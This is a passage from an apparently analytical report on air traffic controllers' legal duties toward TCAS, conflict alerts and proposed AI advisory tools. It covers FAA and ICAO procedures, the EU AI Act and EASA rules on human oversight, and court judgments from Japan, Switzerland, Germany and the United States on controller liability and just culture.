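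The rules also shift responsibility away from the controller. In Europe, once an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, or the pilot reports one, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. In the United States, the controller's responsibility for separating the aircraft ends when it begins the manoeuvre. That responsibility resumes when, for example, the aircraft is back at its assigned altitude, or the crew reports that the manoeuvre is over and the controller sees that separation has been restored.

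Controllers are not responsible for separation while the rules restrict how they manage it. However, a controller who accepts a bad recommendation from ground software remains responsible for the instruction, even if they had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake.

### Safety alerts depend on awareness and judgement

The FAA's safety alert rule, paragraph 2-1-6 of the same manual, leaves much more to the controller. Controllers must issue an alert "if you are aware" that an aircraft is in a position that "in your judgment" puts it unsafely close to terrain, an obstacle or another aircraft. The manual gives safety alerts the same first priority as separating aircraft.

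Leaving action to the controller's judgement dates from the early days of the conflict alert software. An FAA document written while the software was being installed around airports, with completion expected by mid-1978, said that pilots would receive advice or a clearance if the controller judged action necessary. It also warned that the computer might miss a conflict because of poor radar data or an abrupt manoeuvre.

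In the FAA's 2007 study, controllers did not respond to most en route conflict alerts, and were apparently right not to. The FAA could require controllers to issue a safety alert whenever the software detected a conflict, or whenever two aircraft came within a certain distance. A fixed rule like this would be easier to enforce, but calling pilots about every conflict alert would have filled the radio with warnings about aircraft that were not in danger, and pilots might have learned to discount them.

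The drawback of the existing rule is that it places no duty on a controller who has not noticed the danger. The notes to the paragraph, reproduced in *2-1-6. Safety Alert*, reduce this problem by requiring controllers to stay vigilant. They also list workload, traffic, radar quality and the time available as factors that affect whether a controller can reasonably be expected to notice. The notes include conflict alerts among the ways a controller may recognise a danger, so if the software fails to give one, the controller may never become aware enough for the duty to apply. The separate duty to keep aircraft apart would still apply. Courts have had to decide how much legal weight the manual carries.

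Controllers must not assume that a colleague responsible for the aircraft has seen the danger and issued an alert. This is a sensible precaution against two people each relying on the other. The paragraph containing this rule has no warning against assuming that the software would have detected the danger.

When issuing a safety alert, the controller should suggest a way to avoid the danger if feasible, but the pilot decides whether to take it. A pilot therefore has more freedom to reject a controller's safety alert than a TCAS command.

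### When a conflict alert sounds

The FAA's *Section 13. Automation- En Route* requires controllers who receive a conflict alert to "evaluate the reason for the alert without delay and take appropriate action". If the alert involves another controller's aircraft, they must coordinate with that controller unless there is no time. ICAO's air traffic management procedures similarly require controllers to assess the situation without delay and act if necessary, so under both sets of rules the response depends on the controller's assessment.

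An evaluation leaves no trace if the controller decides that no action is needed, so the rule is hard to enforce in the cases where complacency would matter.

Suppressing an alert leaves a record. Under the manual, the computer entry counts as acknowledgement and means that the controller has taken appropriate action or will do so. This helps explain why controllers in the 2007 study feared blame for suppressing an alert, since they make no formal statement if they let it flash. The rule is meant to ensure that controllers take alerts seriously, but it may also encourage them to leave unwanted alerts flashing.

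### Rules on using and distrusting automation

The manual for American controllers requires them to prefer automated procedures when workload, communications and equipment permit. It also gives preference to "closed loop" clearances, which include the point where an aircraft will rejoin its route, over "open loop" ones, such as a heading with no stated end. Entering a closed loop clearance gives the computer a better basis for predicting the aircraft's path, so the rule makes the software more reliable while also increasing controllers' dependence on it.

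Other paragraphs limit that reliance by requiring controllers to keep the altitude in the data block current and to enter a new one when they clear an aircraft to an altitude that differs from the flight plan. In Brazil, by contrast, the software changed the displayed altitude automatically.

American controllers also may not use "coast tracks" to separate aircraft. A coast track is a symbol that the computer keeps moving after it has lost contact with the aircraft. It looks like a measured position but is an estimate, and the FAA does not let controllers judge whether it is good enough. Similarly, if an AI tool is known to perform badly in some situation, such as unusual winds, a rule against using it then would be more dependable than a reminder to use it with care.

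The FAA's *Chapter 1. General* tells controllers to use their best judgement in situations the manual does not cover. These would include many failures of new software, since nobody can write a procedure for an unforeseen failure.

These duties depend on what the software does and apply whether or not it uses AI. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles for showing that AI is safe in aviation, but it does not require controllers to review or override AI advice. For now, American controllers using an AI tool would have the same general duties as with older software: to keep aircraft apart, evaluate alerts and warn pilots of dangers the controllers recognise.

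### The EU AI Act reaches controllers indirectly

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. Providers of systems the Act classifies as high-risk must design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output, or stop the system safely.

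Article 14 does not apply directly to software that helps controllers separate aircraft. A system can become high-risk in two ways:

- Annex III lists high-risk uses. Its entry on critical infrastructure includes safety components for managing road traffic, but does not mention air traffic.
- Annex I lists product safety laws. It includes the EU's main aviation safety regulation, but only for unmanned aircraft and their equipment. That regulation is also in Section B of the annex, and Article 2 of the Act excludes products covered by Section B from most of its requirements, including Article 14.

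Software that manages the controllers themselves may be an exception. Annex III also covers systems that allocate tasks to workers according to their behaviour or personal characteristics, or that monitor their performance. An assistant like CODA, which may use a controller's brain activity to decide which tasks to take over, could arguably fall under that entry. Article 14 would then apply because the system manages an employee, even though its purpose is to help control aircraft.

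The Act affects other air traffic control software through Article 108, which amends the aviation regulation. When the European Commission adopts certain aviation rules about AI safety components, including rules on air traffic management, it must take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act "into account". Article 14, which is in that section, therefore influences future aviation rules but imposes no duty on a control centre today. The Commission could adapt it to aviation instead of copying it.

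The reference to Section 2 also leaves out Article 26, which is in Section 3 and requires organisations using high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Aviation already has its own rules on licensing and training controllers, so this omission may not matter much. But future aviation rules will have to link a tool's design to the staffing of the control room, because an override button is of little use to a controller who is too busy to notice that they need it.

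The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, does not change this position. It came into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Neither date starts an Article 14 duty for software that separates aircraft. In a September conference paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) still described Article 108 as the link between the Act and aviation law.

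### EASA's levels and proposed rules

EASA sorts AI in aviation into four levels according to what the human user does. The examples below apply EASA's descriptions of these levels to tools discussed earlier.

| Level | Relationship between AI and user | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers and analyses information without direct user interaction or a link to decisions | Background analysis of recorded traffic |
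| 1 | AI supports the user's analysis or decisions | A tool that recommends how to resolve a conflict |
| 2 | AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A tool that sends instructions to aircraft while a controller oversees it |
| 3 | AI operates with limited or no real-time human intervention | Software that handles basic traffic by itself |

The levels describe the user's intended role, which may differ from the actual one. A Level 1 tool works much like a Level 3 tool if controllers accept every recommendation without checking. But controllers might supervise a Level 2 tool more closely if they know it is about to act, as in the experiment where people checked an aid more carefully when it would act unless they vetoed it.

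EASA argues in a paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and advises regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also wants the evidence of safety to be proportionate to both the risk and the degree of reliance on the system.

EASA says an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation should be formally qualified if people rely on its output in a safety-related activity without fully and independently verifying it. The tool may not need qualification if they do verify it this way. If the same test were applied to control rooms, most conflict detection tools should be qualified, because controllers can check an alert about two aircraft but cannot independently check every pair the tool has not flagged in a busy sector.

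EASA published its proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to Section 2 of the AI Act and cover data quality, system assurance, human factors and ethics. The notice covers AI-based assistance and "AI-human teaming", according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2026). These correspond roughly to Levels 1 and 2, so software that handled basic traffic without supervision would probably need further rules.

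The proposal also sets out only the general framework. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for each branch of aviation. The agency's September summary of its recent AI work does not mention a second notice, but it lists a draft third issue of its AI guidance, published on 3 June 2026. A control centre can use these documents to prepare, but until the EU completes the process, they do not require the centre to show that controllers can override an AI tool.

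### When advice counts as a decision

EU data protection law offers a test for whether automated advice has become a decision in practice. The EU Court of Justice set it out in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). A lender had refused a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and the applicant wanted to know how the agency had calculated the score. The agency disclosed the score and the general method but withheld the details as a trade secret.

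The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In one case, a credit agency argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

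The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, which the lender generally would not have. The agency, which did have the information, would not have to provide it.

SCHUFA concerns decisions about personal data, so it does not govern a tool that recommends a climb to keep aircraft separated. The judgment is still a useful analogy because the court looked beyond the formal division of responsibility to how the lender actually used the score. A regulator could likewise examine how controllers actually use a recommendation tool that its manufacturer describes as advisory.

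A serious weakness of the analogy is that high acceptance may simply mean that the advice is good. Controllers who accept advice equally often can differ greatly in how many errors they catch. Aviation regulators would therefore need to know how often controllers accept *bad* advice, and whether controllers have their own information to check it against. A lender that receives only a score is less able to spot bad advice than a controller who can see both aircraft on the screen.

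### Testing the duties against a framework

A rule may give someone authority over a machine without making their oversight effective. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for judging whether oversight is effective and uses air traffic control as one of four worked cases. It defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe.

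Under the framework, monitoring requires that relevant information is available and that overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they also need authority, skill and awareness, and an intervention that is feasible with the time and effort available. The table applies these conditions to the duties described above, grouped under access, time, knowledge and authority.

| Duty | Access to information | Time | Knowledge needed | Authority |
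|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot follows a resolution advisory | TCAS displays and announces the command | 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach | How to fly the manoeuvre | Takes priority over the controller |
| Controller evaluates a conflict alert | The screen identifies the aircraft but may not show how urgent the conflict is | Usually two minutes or less | How to tell real conflicts from false ones | May act or leave the aircraft alone |
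| Controller issues a safety alert | The controller must notice the danger | Often seconds | Whether the aircraft are unsafe and how they could avoid each other | May warn, but the pilot decides |
| Controller overrides AI advice | Depends on the data and reasons on display | Seconds to many minutes | When the tool is likely to be wrong | May reject the advice |

The pilot's duty is the most realistic of the four because it requires the least judgement. Even so, pilots often respond weakly or late, as the European radar data showed. The duty to override AI advice is the hardest to assess, because it requires access and knowledge that depend on how the system is designed, and most of these systems have not been designed yet.

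Authority is the easiest condition to satisfy in written rules. In the framework's air traffic control case, controllers and supervisors may reject a recommendation immediately and switch off a malfunctioning system. Rejecting one recommendation is practical if the controller has another solution, but switching off the tool in a busy hour is harder because someone must also be able to reduce the traffic.

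Controllers' knowledge of the system is a weaker point. Gaube and colleagues expect controllers to receive some training on a system's known limitations, and to judge its advice partly by its recent record. But a good recent record can encourage complacency. The framework also lists controllers' workload as a reason that oversight may fail. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but a busy controller who is aware of it may still lack time to check the system's advice.

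The worked case is too generous in treating every decision to accept or override a recommendation as oversight. The framework's definition requires oversight to be deliberate, and a controller who accepts a recommendation without looking at the aircraft has not overseen anything. If these acceptances counted, a control room would look better supervised whenever its software produced more recommendations.

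The framework usefully divides oversight into three layers. Controllers intervene in real time, engineers and experienced controllers study logs of accepted and rejected recommendations to find patterns of error, and compliance staff check whether the organisation meets its obligations. Those studying the logs can spend hours on a decision the controller made in seconds, and can compare many sectors. Their review is too slow to help in a conflict that is already developing, but it allows them to withdraw a faulty tool before another conflict occurs.

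Regulators could turn EASA's question about whether the human role is realistic into a requirement they can check. Before approving a recommendation tool, a regulator could require its developer to run the kind of experiment proposed earlier, which mixes unsafe recommendations with good ones at peak traffic.

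## Court judgments on controllers and their employers

Operating rules require controllers to evaluate alerts and keep aircraft apart, but often let them decide how. After an accident or a near-collision, a court may have to decide whether a controller took enough care, and whether it matters that TCAS or an alert prevented something worse. Courts in four countries have ruled on the events below.

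| Event | Who had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yaizu, Japan, 2001 | Trainee controller and supervisor | Acquittal in 2006, conviction in 2008, upheld in 2010 |
| El Yunque, Puerto Rico, 2002 | US government | No liability, upheld in 2009 |
| Überlingen, Germany, 2002 | German state | Liability in 2006 |
| Überlingen, Germany, 2002 | Eight employees of the Swiss control company | Four convictions and four acquittals in 2007 |
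| Zurich airport, 2011 | Tower controller | Conviction overturned in 2019 |
| Zurich airport, 2012 | Tower controller | Acquittal upheld in 2022 |
| Napf region, Switzerland, 2013 | En route controller | Conviction upheld in 2019 |

The claims against the German state and the US government were civil, and the other cases were criminal.

### Japan: TCAS as evidence against the controllers

At Yaizu, a trainee controller told Japan Airlines flight 907 to descend instead of flight 958, and the supervisor did not notice. Prosecutors charged both controllers with causing injury through professional negligence. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them on 20 March 2006. According to *東京高裁、管制官2名に対し不当判決* (2008), a newsletter from the pilots' union ALPA Japan, the district court reasoned that the accident happened within a complex control system and that individual controllers should not bear criminal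 responsibility for it.

The Tokyo High Court reversed the controllers' acquittals on 11 April 2008 and imposed prison sentences of 12 and 18 months, suspended for three years. It held that the controllers could have foreseen the TCAS commands because they knew the flight plans and the surrounding traffic. It also thought that a TCAS command would not normally contradict a correct instruction. The Japanese aviation safety council 航空安全推進連絡会議 rejected both points in *ニアミス事故控訴審判決に対する見解と今後の活動* (2008). The council argued that pilots needed a clear rule for cases where TCAS and air traffic control disagree, because TCAS works independently.

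On 26 October 2010 the Supreme Court of Japan upheld the convictions by four votes to one. The defence had argued that the mistaken instruction was not dangerous in itself. If flight 907 had descended and flight 958 had stayed level, they would have crossed about 1,000 feet apart. That was half the minimum vertical separation then required at that height, but enough to prevent a collision.

The majority answered that flight 958 was unlikely to stay level. Given the positions of the two aircraft, TCAS would probably tell flight 958's crew to descend, and the trainee's instruction would then send both aircraft down together. In a separate opinion supporting the majority, Justice Miyakawa thought it unrealistic to expect the captain to ignore such a command. TCAS therefore made the controllers' legal position worse, because without it their mistake might have produced a poor but workable solution.

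The defence also argued that the captain of flight 907 had broken the chain of causation by following the controller instead of TCAS. The majority disagreed because it did not consider the captain's choice abnormal. Under a government circular, pilots would not break the law by leaving their assigned altitude to follow TCAS, but the circular did not specify which instruction had priority. The airline's manual required pilots to follow TCAS immediately, unless the captain judged this dangerous. The captain could see the other aircraft, had already begun to descend and feared a stall. The court found that the 747 could have climbed without stalling, but that nobody had properly informed crews of this. Because the trainee's instruction had strongly influenced the captain, the majority held that the near-collision resulted from the danger that instruction had created.

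In dissent, Justice Sakurai considered the captain's choice to continue descending abnormal enough to break the chain of causation. The captain had weighed several circumstances and testified that it was the captain's own decision. It was also objectively wrong, and Sakurai attributed the error to the authorities and the airline, which should have explained the aircraft's performance and taught pilots that TCAS took priority. American manuals already gave it priority.

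Sakurai also doubted that the controllers could have foreseen what happened. Their screens did not show TCAS commands, and they learned of the commands only after the near-collision. Even if they could have predicted that TCAS would intervene, they had no reason to expect a crew to fly against its commands.

The majority's reasoning on foreseeability is vulnerable. If the controllers could foresee that TCAS would tell flight 958 to descend, they could also foresee that it would tell flight 907 to climb, and the mistaken instruction would have done little harm if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The convictions therefore require that the controllers could foresee one crew following TCAS and the other following the controller. They could have foreseen this, because the controller had told only flight 907 to descend and no clear rule required its captain to abandon that instruction. But the trainee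 began speaking 12 seconds after the conflict alert appeared, which left almost no time to work this out.

Prosecutors would find the same argument about causation harder to make today, because the majority relied on the lack of a priority rule and international rules now require pilots to follow TCAS. Prosecutors could reply that pilots still often fail to follow it, as European radar data show, so a controller can still foresee that failure.

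The majority accepted that the missing rule and the missing information had contributed to the accident, but held that this meant only that the two controllers should not bear all the responsibility. Miyakawa wrote that such failings could reduce a sentence but not excuse the offence, and that an emergency required controllers to be even calmer and more accurate than usual. That is a demanding standard for controllers who have just realised they forgot an aircraft. The Japan Times reported that the suspended sentences became final and both controllers lost their jobs.

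### Überlingen: the employer and the state

The controller who told the Tupolev to descend at Überlingen never stood trial. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in 2004, while the authorities were still investigating. Prosecutors charged eight other employees of Skyguide, the company that runs Swiss air traffic control.

On 4 September 2007 the district court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four of the eight defendants of negligent manslaughter, according to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007). Three managers received suspended one-year prison sentences. The fourth, who had been in charge of the maintenance work that night, was fined 13,500 francs. The court acquitted the other four. Prosecutors had also sought a prison sentence for a surviving controller, who was not convicted.

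The presiding judge said the managers had failed to take sufficient care by leaving one controller in charge of the whole centre at night. The Swiss judgment therefore placed responsibility on those who had decided how many people would be available to notice a conflict while some equipment was out of service. No court had to decide whether the controller on duty was also at fault.

Bashkirian Airlines, which operated the Tupolev, sued Germany for 2.6 million euros over the collision. On 27 July 2006, a court in Constance found the German state responsible. According to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006), this was because Germany had let Skyguide control part of its airspace without ever validly transferring the sovereign task of keeping it safe. The court left the amount of compensation to be decided later.

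The presiding judge in Constance also said that the collision could have been avoided if the warning program and the telephone had been working. But the state was liable because it had not transferred the task lawfully, and it would presumably have been equally liable if the controller had ignored a working alert. The Barcelona judgments on the makers of TCAS, by contrast, concern the equipment.

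### Napf: a conviction although the warnings worked

On 12 April 2013 the crew of Ryanair flight 3595 expected turbulence and asked to climb to 38,000 feet, but did not give their call sign. The controller did not check who had asked and cleared a different Ryanair flight. The crew of 3595 read back the clearance with their own call sign, but the controller did not react to this, and they began to climb towards a TAP Air Portugal airliner.

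The ground conflict alert went off 46 seconds after the read-back. Twelve seconds later the two aircraft were at their closest, 0.8 nautical miles and 650 feet apart, when the rules required 5 miles or 1,000 feet. Nobody was hurt. AIN's *ATC Reps Warn of Safety Fallout from Swiss Court Ruling* (2019) quotes Skyguide as saying that "the safety nets on the ground and in the air worked as planned".

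Accounts differ on which safety net resolved the conflict. *Conviction of air traffic controller* (2019), a commentary by the law firm VISCHER, says the ground system ordered the crews to take evasive action, but a ground alert only warns the controller. According to extracts from the trial judgment, published as the Bundesstrafgericht's *TPF 2019 8* (2019), the crews manoeuvred after the ground alert, on the controller's instruction and on corresponding commands from their onboard TCAS.

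Swiss federal prosecutors charged the controller with negligently disrupting public transport. Under Article 237 of the criminal code, this offence requires a concrete danger to somebody's life or health, but no injury. The Bundesstrafgericht, Switzerland's federal criminal court, convicted the controller on 30 May 2018 and imposed a conditional fine of 18,000 francs with two years' probation.

The defence argued that the warning systems had brought the risk under control. The court replied that such systems are meant to warn of danger, so their activation confirmed that there was danger. It took the TCAS commands as a sign that a collision had been close.

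A TCAS command by itself is weak evidence that the controller's plan was unsound, because TCAS can issue one even when the plan is sound. The distance between the aircraft gave the court better evidence. At a closing speed of 480 knots, they would cover 0.8 nautical miles in six seconds.

Switzerland's supreme court, the Bundesgericht, dismissed the controller's appeal on 27 June 2019 in judgment 6B_1220/2018. According to VISCHER, it held that controllers have a special monitoring role and must anticipate other people's mistakes. The defence had argued that the flight paths would not have crossed even without evasive action. The court answered that outside influences can always affect a flight, so controllers must maintain the minimum distances.

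The experts also disagreed about how severe the incident was. The Swiss safety investigators put it in the international category A, a serious risk of collision, while EUROCONTROL put it in the less serious category B. Bärtschi (2019), in *Neues aus Literatur, Judikatur und Politik*, quotes the Bundesgericht's answer that a different classification was not enough to cast doubt on the Swiss one. The defence would have had to show that the investigators' assessment was flawed. The court also treated whether there was a concrete danger as a legal question for judges, not a technical one for experts.

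VISCHER objects that the Bundesgericht in effect punished an abstract danger, because it expected the controller to allow for additional risks and for the failure of every other protection. The criticism has some merit if the court reasoned from what might have happened. But the aircraft had come much closer together than the separation minimum allowed, and the Bundesgericht stressed this when it acquitted another controller four months later.

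### Zurich airport: two acquittals

On 15 March 2011 a tower controller at Zurich cleared two airliners to take off on crossing runways at almost the same time. One crew saw the other aircraft and braked at 135 knots, when they were about 550 metres, or about eight seconds, from the crossing. Their aircraft stopped before reaching it, and the other crew noticed nothing.

The district court acquitted the controller in 2016 because the circumstances in the tower had not been fully manageable. The higher cantonal court thought a comparable controller could have managed them, and convicted the controller in 2018. It accepted that the braking had endangered nobody, but based the conviction on what could have happened if the crew had started braking two seconds later, on the controller's order.

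In *6B_332/2019* (2019), the Bundesgericht overturned that conviction because only the actual events can establish a concrete danger. Two aircraft moving towards the same crossing were an abstract danger, which the crew's presence of mind had kept from becoming concrete. The court distinguished the Napf case because the aircraft there had come much too close, TCAS had issued a command and the investigators had found a serious risk of collision.

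The case from 22 August 2012 involved an airliner taking off and a light aircraft approaching a crossing runway. The controller told the light aircraft to continue its approach and four seconds later cleared the airliner for take-off. Thirty-two seconds after that, the controller told the light aircraft to turn away. The tower's runway conflict alarm sounded one second later. The controller then told the pilots to tighten the turn, and TCAS gave the airliner's crew a traffic advisory but no command.

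The district court convicted this controller in 2019, but the higher cantonal court acquitted the controller, and the Bundesgericht upheld the acquittal in *6B_427/2021* (2022). The judges accepted that the controller had a credible plan and had corrected the situation twice before a concrete danger arose. Prosecutors argued that only luck and the skill of a flying instructor on board had prevented an accident, but the judges thought any qualified private pilot should have been able to make the turn.

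| | Zurich, 2011 | Zurich, 2012 | Napf, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to react | One of the crews | The controller | The ground conflict alert |
| Closest approach | One aircraft stopped before the crossing | About 265 m horizontally and 30 m vertically | About 1,500 m horizontally and 200 m vertically |
| TCAS | No role in the judgment | Traffic advisory only | Commands to manoeuvre |
| Final result | Acquittal | Acquittal | Conviction |

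The aircraft in the 2012 case came much closer than those at Napf, so distance alone cannot explain these results. A light aircraft turning near an airport under a controller's instructions is a different risk from two airliners converging at cruising speed without the controller's knowledge. In the 2012 case, the court also had an expert's opinion that the light aircraft had stayed within safe limits throughout.

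In *Just Culture im Strafrecht*, Müller (2020), a former head of the Swiss civil aviation office, is less convinced by the distinction. In Müller's view, the Bundesgericht could have acquitted the Napf controller by similar reasoning, since the ground alert had sounded and both crews had obeyed immediately. The best answer is that the Napf crews escaped a danger that already existed, whereas the crew in 2011 prevented one from arising. But the Bundesgericht itself describes the difference between an abstract and a concrete danger as one of degree. Whether a controller is guilty after making a mistake may therefore depend on how early somebody else reacts.

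### El Yunque: what the controller knew

On 5 January 2002 a small aircraft flew into high ground near El Yunque, a mountain in Puerto Rico, killing the pilot and four family members. The pilot was flying under visual flight rules, navigating by looking outside and staying out of cloud. Relatives and an insurer sued the US government, which American law allows when a federal employee's negligence causes harm. They conceded the pilot had been negligent but argued the controller shared the blame. The government won at trial, and the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the result in *Wojciechowicz v. United States* (2009).

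The claim rested mainly on two paragraphs of the FAA's manual for controllers. One required controllers to keep aircraft 3 miles from prominent obstructions shown on the radar screen. The other was the safety alert rule, which applies only if the controller is aware of the danger.

The families argued that violating the manual was automatically negligent, as violating a federal regulation would be. The First Circuit disagreed, holding that the manual is an internal guideline that only indicates the standard of care, although a "substantial and unjustified failure" to follow a mandatory procedure is persuasive evidence of carelessness. Judge Lipez, who dissented, pointed out that a federal regulation requires controllers to follow the manual, and concluded that its mandatory provisions have the force of law.

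The majority did not decide whether the 3-mile rule covered visual flights. Even if the rule did cover them, the last radar return had shown the aircraft 4.7 miles from the peak, and the manual did not say how early a controller had to act. The controller could also assume that the pilot was obeying the rules unless there was evidence to the contrary. This pilot had flown the route more than 200 times, could see the mountain and the cloud, and had reported no difficulty.

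The safety alert claim failed because the controller did not know that the aircraft was in danger. The screen showed the aircraft's height above sea level, but not the height of the ground below it. The families argued that an aircraft flying towards a mountain and below its peak was plainly in danger. The court replied that a pilot flying under visual flight rules may legally fly lower than the surrounding terrain and can turn at any time.

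The families mentioned a "vector link", software that would have shown the controller the computer's prediction of the aircraft's path some minutes ahead, but the First Circuit considered it immaterial to the trial court's findings. After radar contact was lost, the computer displayed an estimated position for another 24 seconds. The controller called the pilot within 43 seconds after that display ended and got no answer.

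Judge Lipez objected that the majority had in effect abolished the controller's duty. Pilots flying visually are given a second layer of protection because they sometimes make unexpected mistakes. If controllers may rely on the pilot until a mistake becomes foreseeable, that second layer is missing when it would be most useful. This is a strong objection to the idea that each layer of protection can rely on the others, but it assumes that the 3-mile rule applied to visual flights, which the majority left open.

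Because a controller's legal duty depends on what the controller knows, better tools can expand that duty as well as help the controller meet it. The families would have had a stronger case if the screen had shown the terrain, or if the controller had switched on a predicted flight path that ran into the mountain.

### Safety nets and automated advice in court

The Swiss judgments come closest to a rule on safety nets. Under them, a working safety net does not excuse a controller once a concrete danger exists, even if nobody is hurt. A pilot or controller who reacts early enough can prevent the offence. By the same logic, an automated warning that had this effect should help the controller. In Japan, TCAS did not excuse the controllers either, and the majority of the court used its predictable behaviour to show that their mistake was dangerous.

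The American and Swiss courts also differed on how far controllers may rely on other people. The First Circuit let the controller assume that the pilot was following the rules, while the Bundesgericht expected controllers to anticipate mistakes. This difference is smaller than it appears, because the facts of the cases were different. The Napf controller was responsible for separating the aircraft and had just heard the wrong crew read back a clearance. In the Puerto Rico case, the pilot was responsible for avoiding the terrain and had given no sign of trouble.

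The Japanese controllers were guilty of giving and failing to correct a mistaken instruction, the Napf controller of failing to check who had received a clearance, and the Überlingen managers of leaving only one controller on duty. None of these courts punished anyone for following or rejecting automated advice as such, and no judgment was based on a controller's failure to respond to a conflict alert or a low-altitude warning. The captain at Yaizu and the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen flew against TCAS commands, but they were not defendants in any of these cases. The Japanese court considered the captain's choice because it affected the controllers' guilt.

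At both Yaizu and Napf, the crew that started to manoeuvre had read back the instruction with its own call sign, so the convicted controllers had heard direct evidence that the wrong aircraft was responding. A controller who accepts a plausible but wrong recommendation from software may have no comparable evidence. A court that asks what the controller could have noticed should treat that mistake more leniently than a missed read-back, unless the screen displayed a warning sign or the controller had learned that the tool was unreliable in such cases.

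### Does prosecution discourage reporting?

Controllers' organisations have objected to these prosecutions mainly because, they argue, controllers will report fewer incidents if a report can lead to a trial. Aviation depends on people reporting their own mistakes, including harmless ones. Under a policy called "just culture", employers and authorities do not punish honest mistakes, but still punish gross negligence and deliberate violations.

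The international federations of controllers and pilots took this argument to Tokyo in January 2009, before the Supreme Court's decision, according to ATC Network's *Japans Opportunity to Improve Aviation Safety* (2009). After the decision, The Japan Times warned that controllers who feared indictment might withhold information from accident investigators. European controllers' unions used stronger language about the 2011 Zurich case in ATCEUC's *Swiss Prosecutors are endangering the safety of European Aviation* (2018). The British controllers' guild, GATCO, complained that the controller had faced prosecution for more than seven years over an incident that hurt nobody.

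In *Just Culture in Switzerland* (Hummel and Baumgartner, 2023), that controller, Fabian Hummel, recalls feeling stress whenever an official-looking letter arrived. The final acquittal came more than eight years after the incident, and Hummel did not return to the tower as a fully qualified controller until the end of 2021. Colleagues who watched this could reasonably conclude that prosecution is worth avoiding even if it ends in acquittal.

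The argument against shielding controllers from prosecution rests on equality before the law. In 2016 the Bülach court acquitted Hummel but rejected the suggestion that just culture should have prevented the prosecution. Swiss law requires prosecutors to investigate apparent offences, and they cannot exempt a profession on their own. Justice Miyakawa doubted that the Japanese public would accept immunity for mistakes like those at Yaizu, even to improve accident investigations. Justice Sakurai said the risk that people would conceal mistakes was an important question for the future.

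The argument about reporting is plausible, but it is a prediction. Counting reports alone would not test it, because traffic and reporting rules also change. A better test would compare reports with events that software detects automatically. If radar software recorded 100 losses of separation a year, and controllers reported 80 of them before a conviction but only 60 afterwards, the drop would support the organisations' claim.

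The airport and the control company continued to learn from the 2011 incident during the prosecution. Hummel and Baumgartner count 21 changes at the two organisations, including better detection of conflicts on crossing runways, an alert for conflicting clearances and an extra tower controller in busy periods. However, the investigators had published their report in 2012, two years before prosecutors brought charges, so the case is weak evidence of what people would disclose if they already expected a trial.

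Automatic detection makes a loss of separation harder to hide, but software cannot record why a controller missed it. Only the controller can explain that an alert looked like a nuisance, or that a tool had seemed reliable until then. Anyone studying how controllers depend on automation needs these explanations, but a controller who fears prosecution has good reason to keep them private. As Müller points out, criminal law protects that silence because suspects need not incriminate themselves, while just culture calls for openness.

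Using safety investigations as criminal evidence makes the conflict worse. When the Bülach court tried the 2012 case, it noted that people who are unsure whether there was danger have an understandable interest in telling safety investigators there was, so that somebody examines the incident. They may then repeat the statement to prosecutors to protect their credibility. The court concluded that such interviews could hardly establish danger in the legal sense. Keeping the interviews out of criminal files would help people speak openly to investigators without giving controllers immunity for what they did.

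Existing protection for people who report is narrow. EU rules, which Switzerland has adopted, require states not to start proceedings over unintentional violations they know about only from a report, but do not affect national criminal law. Müller explains that the Swiss exemption excludes gross negligence, accidents and serious incidents. The Napf case would not have qualified, because the trial court classified it as a serious incident.

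Swiss reformers have proposed broader exemptions. A parliamentary initiative by Gregor Rutz would have courts waive punishment for people who report an incident if it involved no injuries, major damage or gross negligence. An earlier expert commission had gone further and proposed waiving punishment whenever guilt was slight, even if the consequences were serious. Many of those consulted objected that this ignored victims, and the government insisted that both guilt and consequences be slight. In December 2022 the government favoured separate solutions for each sector, which left aviation to seek its own change in the law. Hummel and Baumgartner still considered the outcome uncertain in 2023.

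Like the EU rule, the Rutz proposal applies only if the authorities learned of the incident solely through the report. Müller warns that they will often hear of a serious event from another source at the same time or earlier. Automation makes this more likely, since a conflict alert or a TCAS command can leave a record before the controller has written anything. A controller who reports a mistake promptly and honestly could then lose the protection because the software had detected it first.

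## Liability of manufacturers and the dispute over who should answer

The courts described so far judged controllers, managers and states. After the Überlingen collision, relatives of 30 passengers who died also sued two companies over the TCAS units on both aircraft. Three Spanish courts ruled on the claim, and each divided responsibility differently.

### Three judgments on one accident

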